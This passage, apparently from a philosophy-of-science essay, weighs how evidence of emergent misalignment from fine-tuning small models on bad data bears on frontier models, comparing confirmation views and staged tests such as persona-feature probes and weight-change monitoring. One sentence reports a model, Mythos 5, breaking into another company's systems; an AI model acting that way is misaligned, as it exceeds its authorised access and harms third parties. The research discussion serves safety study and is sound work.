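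Researchers who study emergent misalignment choose data that they expect to cause it. Stronger evidence would come from a company that fine-tuned a model for an ordinary purpose and later found that the data contained many errors and the model had become harmful on other subjects. This would show that the effect does not depend on researchers' unusually uniform datasets. If the company's model were a close relative of the frontier model, the case would also suggest that the frontier model's safety training does not prevent the effect.

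A developer that lets customers fine-tune its models could look for such cases systematically by giving every customer's model the same alignment test, then comparing models whose training data contained many errors with models whose data contained few. Customers who are careless with their data may also differ in other ways, which would confound the comparison. The developer could reduce that problem by correcting the errors in some datasets, retraining on the corrected versions and testing again.

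A single case that nobody planted is usually weak evidence about causes. Anthropic had the training records of Mythos 5 but could not establish why the model broke into another company's systems. Finding no cases is also hard to interpret unless the developer can show that its search would have found any that existed, for example by hiding a few deliberately misaligned models among the ones it tests.

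### Four verdicts on one case

Suppose five independent experiments on small models have succeeded and a forecast based on them has held at 70 billion parameters, but nobody has yet examined the frontier model. Philosophers from the black hole debate and philosophers of biology would disagree about what this shows.

Dardashti and colleagues defend the argument from universality. They would count the small experiment's result as confirmation, up to the ceiling, if there is a respectable argument for $X$, such as a reason why size should not matter.

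Crowther and colleagues would say that the experiments have confirmed something about models that meet the conditions of $X$, but not that this frontier model is one of them. They would object to any number above 0.56, because anyone who gives one takes for granted that $X$ bears on the target. But they hold that an experiment can be confirmatory if scientists can test it against its target, even if the model works by analogy. A developer that can fine-tune its frontier model could run such a test.

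Before accepting any confirmation, defenders of material analogy, such as Nappo and Cangiotti, would want a list of similarities relevant to the cause of the misbehaviour and a search for critical differences. This approach suits language models better than dumb holes. Dardashti and colleagues reject Hesse's account for dumb holes because they think a fluid and a black hole have no physical property in common. A small transformer and a large one share many properties. The obvious candidate for a critical difference is the frontier model's greater ability to recognise bad advice.

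Researchers using Steel's method of comparative process tracing would take a measurement at the step where the small and frontier models are most likely to differ. In this case, they would test whether a frontier model that correctly classifies the advice as bad still learns to give bad advice in general. For process tracing, that result would be more useful than results from a sixth small model.

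Process tracing seems the most useful approach. Defenders of universality are right that the small experiments can count as evidence before anyone looks at the frontier model, but how much they count depends on the link between $X$ and $M$. The other three positions all focus on that link, and process tracing provides a procedure for investigating it.

How much evidence is enough also depends on what the developer plans to do with it. Gupta and colleagues suggest that evidence of what a model does can justify monitoring and further investigation, and that evidence that the behaviour causes harm strengthens the case for restricting the model's release. They call for evidence about causes only to support arguments that a system will stay safe in untested conditions. By these standards, the five small experiments already justify testing the frontier model.

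### Where partial access breaks the circle

The extrapolator's circle does not look inescapable, because a developer can learn about a frontier model in stages and does not have to know either everything about it or nothing.

Before any fine-tuning, researchers can look for features like GPT-4o's toxic persona and strengthen them to see whether the model starts giving harmful answers. They can also ask the model to judge the bad advice, and measure how similar its internal activity is when it processes that advice and when it processes other subjects. These tests can't show whether fine-tuning will make the model broadly harmful, but each gives evidence about one of the further assumptions behind $M$.

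The developer can then briefly fine-tune a copy and look for early signs. Schreiber and Goldstein describe work by another team that compared a model's weight changes during fine-tuning with a direction already associated with misalignment. The comparison detected misalignment without asking the model any questions, though so far only in models with seven billion parameters. Such a measurement could serve the same purpose as DNA adducts did for aflatoxin. Before trusting it, the developer would have to show in several smaller models that the sign reliably appears before harmful answers and does not appear in copies trained on good advice.

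Finally, the developer can run the full fine-tuning and test the result. The answer for that model and dataset then no longer depends on extrapolating from small models, which mainly helped the developer decide what to test and where to look.

Outsiders can take all of these steps with an open-weight model, but with a closed model they may only be able to ask it to judge the advice.

If the bad examples were part of the pretraining data, even the developer can't run the full test at a reasonable cost. It could resume training from an intermediate checkpoint with the bad examples mixed in, but König and colleagues classify this as a proxy for training from scratch, so the developer would need separate evidence that the two have the same effect. If the model does not exist yet, the developer can examine only its predecessors, but it can record a forecast for the new model now and test it as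 soon as the first checkpoint is ready.
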